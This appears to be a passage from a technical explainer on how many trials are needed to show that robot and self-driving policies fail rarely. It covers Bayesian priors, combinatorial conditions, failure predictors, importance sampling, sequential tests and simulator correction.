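Morton and colleagues describe a way to carry over some of the evidence. Let λ be the rate of harmful events, measured so that 1 is the highest acceptable rate, and let one unit of testing be the distance in which a car at that limit would have one event on average. The engineer describes what she believes about λ before the new tests with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities. If its mean is μ and its variance is σ², the distribution has two parameters:

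α₀ = μ²/σ², β₀ = μ/σ²

After N units of testing with K events, α₀ becomes α₀ + K and β₀ becomes β₀ + N. The engineer accepts the car when at least 95% of the updated distribution lies below λ = 1.

Suppose the engineer estimates from the previous version's record that the rate is half the limit, so μ is 0.5, and sets σ² to 0.1. The new version then needs 0.54 units without an event. For fatal crashes, that is 54 million miles instead of 300 million. If the previous version only just met the limit, so that μ is 1, the same variance raises the requirement to 570 million miles.

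The variance reflects how closely the engineer expects the new version to resemble the old one. The engineer has to choose it without a formula, and for a retrained network there may be little evidence to justify a small value. Still, the method makes the assumption visible, which is better than adding up the miles of several versions without stating it. For a change that can't affect the robot's decisions, such as a new paint colour, the old trials still count in full.

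### Why combinations cost more

Suppose an engineer wants to check three factors, such as lighting, friction and delay, at ten levels each. Varying one factor at a time gives her 30 conditions to check, but if the factors can interact, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations.

Each condition needs 59 clean trials to bring its own limit below 5%, which makes 1,770 trials for the separate checks and 59,000 for the joint ones. But with so many limits at 95% confidence, some will probably be wrong. GS and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the conditions. The separate checks then need 125 clean trials each (3,750 in total), and the joint checks need 194 each (194,000 in total). At a minute per trial, the joint checks would take four and a half months of nonstop testing.

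Experiments by GS and colleagues show why an engineer can't safely skip the combinations. They tested a policy that drives a simulated car, with 10,000 runs for each condition. A run failed if the car didn't complete its task or if it exceeded a fixed limit on unsafe behaviour.

| Layout of the course | Sensor noise | Over the safety budget | Task not completed | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
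| Usual | None | 19.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Usual | Some | 15.3% | 58.9% | 64.8% |
| Mildly changed | None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.9% |
| Mildly changed | Some | 14.1% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| Greatly changed | None | 68.3% | 0.0% | 68.3% |

Adding noise on the mildly changed course reduced unsafe runs from 91% to 14%, although an engineer would expect from the separate tests that noise and a changed layout together would be worse than either alone. One possible reason is that a car that can't find its way to the goal also passes fewer hazards. The engineer also couldn't have tested only the greatest change and assumed that smaller ones were safer, because the mild change caused more unsafe runs.

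Changing several factors at once can also lower a robot's success rate more than changing one. According to Abuelsamen, success on the robot-arm benchmark The Colosseum fell by a third to a half when one factor changed, and by more than three quarters when all of them changed together.

One way to avoid testing all 1,000 combinations is to assume that every failure depends on at most two of the three factors. In that case, 100 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of levels. They would include the distance error and the delay that together make the braking robot hit the box, but they could miss a failure that needs three particular levels at once.

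The other way is to choose the conditions for each trial at random, with each condition as likely as it will be in use. The limit of 3/n then applies to the robot's average failure rate, however many factors there are, so 30,000 trials without a failure still establish a limit of 1 in 10,000. But the average can hide a dangerous combination. If one of the 1,000 combinations always causes a failure but occurs only once in 50,000 trials, the robot would probably pass. In a warehouse that has that combination all day, it would fail every time.

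### Four questions with different costs

Instead of showing that failures are rare, an engineer may want to find a failure, measure the failure rate, compare two versions of the policy or check a repair. The table shows how many trials each task takes if the robot's true failure rate is one in 10,000 trials. The first three tasks use random testing.

| Aim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 30,000 |
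| An estimate of the failure rate to within about 20% | 960,000 |
| An 80% chance of showing that a new version fails half as often | About 370,000 of each version |
| Evidence that a repair worked, for a failure that recurs in one run out of five from the same start | 14 clean replays |

These numbers explain why a method can save a great deal of work on one task and almost none on another.

### Predicting which runs will fail

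Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict how likely a robot is to fail from a given starting condition. A good robot almost never fails, which leaves the network little to learn from, so they used records from earlier in the robot's training, when it failed more often. The network also takes the stage of training as an input, so it can learn from the weaker versions which starting conditions are difficult and apply this to the final one.

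To find a failure, a program draws many starting conditions at random, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the robot from there. It repeats this until the robot fails. Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. They used five versions of each, and the table gives the median results. The last two rows show how many runs each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

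| Aim and robot | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once, more than in its whole training. The predictor cut the computing time for the search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

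A simpler program reran the starts from which the robot had failed during training, and it often found failures much faster than random testing did. It found none for one of the five humanoids, because that humanoid had learned to handle all those starts but still fell from others.

The predictor also helped choose between versions of the robot. Uesato and colleagues compared versions of the humanoid from 50 stages of its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

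The savings depend on weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final version. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final robot fails in an entirely new way. This matters when the last stage of training changes a policy's behaviour, as reinforcement learning after imitation can. Both of their robots were also simulated. On a real arm, an engineer can place an object in a chosen position but can't choose the small slips and delays that may determine the outcome.

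### Counting difficult runs at their true weight

If a program deliberately picks difficult starts, the share of runs that fail is far higher than in normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of start x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the tests. Each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), and the estimate of the failure rate is:

P = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · cᵢ

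Here cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 1% of the boxes an arm handles are slippery, the arm drops one slippery box in 100, and it never drops the others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random trials would produce one failure on average. If the engineer uses slippery boxes in half the trials, she can expect 50 failures. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, which is still 1 in 10,000. With 50 failures instead of one, the estimate is much more precise.

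Uesato and colleagues prove that if f(x) is the true probability of failure from start x, the estimate varies least when testers pick starts with probability proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root spreads the tests more widely than f(x) would, so moderately risky starts also get tested.

The estimate can be wrong if the arm sometimes fails from starts that the engineer thinks are safe. Suppose the arm also drops one ordinary box in 20,000. The true failure rate is then about 1.5 in 10,000. In 5,000 trials with ordinary boxes, there is a 78% chance that the arm drops none, and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. If it drops one, that failure counts 99 times as much as a failure with a slippery box, and the estimate rises to about 3 in 10,000. The predictor therefore saves far less work in estimating a failure rate than in finding one failure of any kind, because an accurate rate has to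 include every important kind of failure in the right proportion.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones, and using the random results if they include several failures. At worst this doubles the number of tests. It doesn't help when the random tests find no failures, which is the usual result for a very safe robot.

Accelerated driving tests use the same idea. A simulator might make another car cut in once a mile instead of once every 1,000 miles, and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If drivers really cut in once every 500 miles, the estimated crash rate is half the true one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, point out that earlier work on self-driving cars has this weakness because the real mix of situations is hard to model. Adaptive stress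 testing returns only one path to a failure, so it doesn't give a rate.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An engineer comparing two policies may see after 15 trials that one is much better. But if she checks the results after every trial and stops when the difference looks significant, each check is another opportunity to mistake luck for a real difference, as in the extended test of 30,000 trials. A *sequential test* uses a stricter stopping rule so that she can check as often as she likes.

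Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, in which the old policy scores r₀ and the new one r₁, they update it:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ · [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ determines how much the next pair can change X. With ξ at 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The test ends in favour of the new policy when X reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The program may adjust ξ between trials, using only earlier results.

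They applied such tests to existing results for robot arms. One policy was trained broadly and then on the task, while the other was trained only on the task. In the original study, each policy made 50 real attempts or 200 simulated ones per task.

| Scoring | Trials saved on real arms | Trials saved in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 16–25% | 25–35% |
| Partial credit for completed steps | About 45% | About 70% |

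On a simulated fruit-sorting task, a test using partial credit settled the comparison after 18 attempts per policy, while the best pass-or-fail test needed 77. Partial credit saves attempts when one policy is clearly better. On one real task, no method could tell the policies apart in 50 attempts.

Abuelsamen gives comparable figures for tests with a fixed number of trials. About 100 trials are needed to measure a single success rate to within ten percentage points, and 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference between two policies if they disagree in 30% of pairs.

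Partial credit measures progress, so a policy can score higher and still cause more harm. The method by Snyder and colleagues works with any score with fixed limits, including clearance or contact force, but it compares averages, and a robot with more clearance on average may still hit people more often.

Sequential tests, which can stop early, also can't reduce the number of trials needed to show that failures are rare. If a rule accepts a robot after fewer than about 30,000 clean trials, a robot that fails once in 10,000 trials has more than a 5% chance of passing. Stopping early saves time only with bad robots. A robot that fails once in 100 trials would usually be rejected within the first few hours.

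### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, recreates n real trials in a simulator, measures the average difference, and uses it to correct a much larger set of simulations:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + average of all simulated scores

Yᵢ is the real score in trial i, and fᵢ is the simulated score for the same object and starting position. Suppose a policy averages 0.60 in 60 real trials, 0.70 in the simulated copies of those trials, and 0.72 over all the simulations. The simulated copies score 0.10 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. Even a large average error in the simulator doesn't harm the estimate, as long as the error is similar each time.

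Tests of the method used a real arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each comparison used 60 real results, their simulated copies, and 700 to 2,100 additional simulations.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

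The last two rows use the same arm, policy and simulator. Leaving out the hardest starting position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict. SureSim helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores, Yᵢ − fᵢ, vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. An engineer can check this with a small set of paired real and simulated scores before running thousands of simulations.

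SureSim estimates an average score, but for rare failures the number of real trials still limits what the engineer can conclude. Suppose 60 real trials, their simulated copies and a million more simulations all go well. A failure that happens only on the real robot could still occur in up to 4.9% of trials, because only the 60 real trials could have revealed it. To bring that figure down to 1 in 10,000, the engineer again needs about 30,000 real trials, however many simulations she adds. She can avoid this only with independent evidence that the simulator includes every important cause of failure.

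### From a failure to its cause

None of these methods identifies the cause of a failure, but the predictor by Uesato and colleagues finds a start from which the robot is likely to fail. This reduces the number of replays needed for diagnosis, which depends on how often the failure recurs. If it recurs in one run out of five, 14 replays without a failure after a change give 95% confidence that the change reduced the failure rate from that start. If it recurs in one run out of 100, the engineer needs 299.

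A sequential comparison may show in 20 trials that the new policy is better, but not which action or component made the difference. Importance sampling can measure the failure rate precisely, but the engineer may still have 50 failures to explain. After she finds the cause and retrains the policy, the 14 replays show only that this one failure has become rarer.
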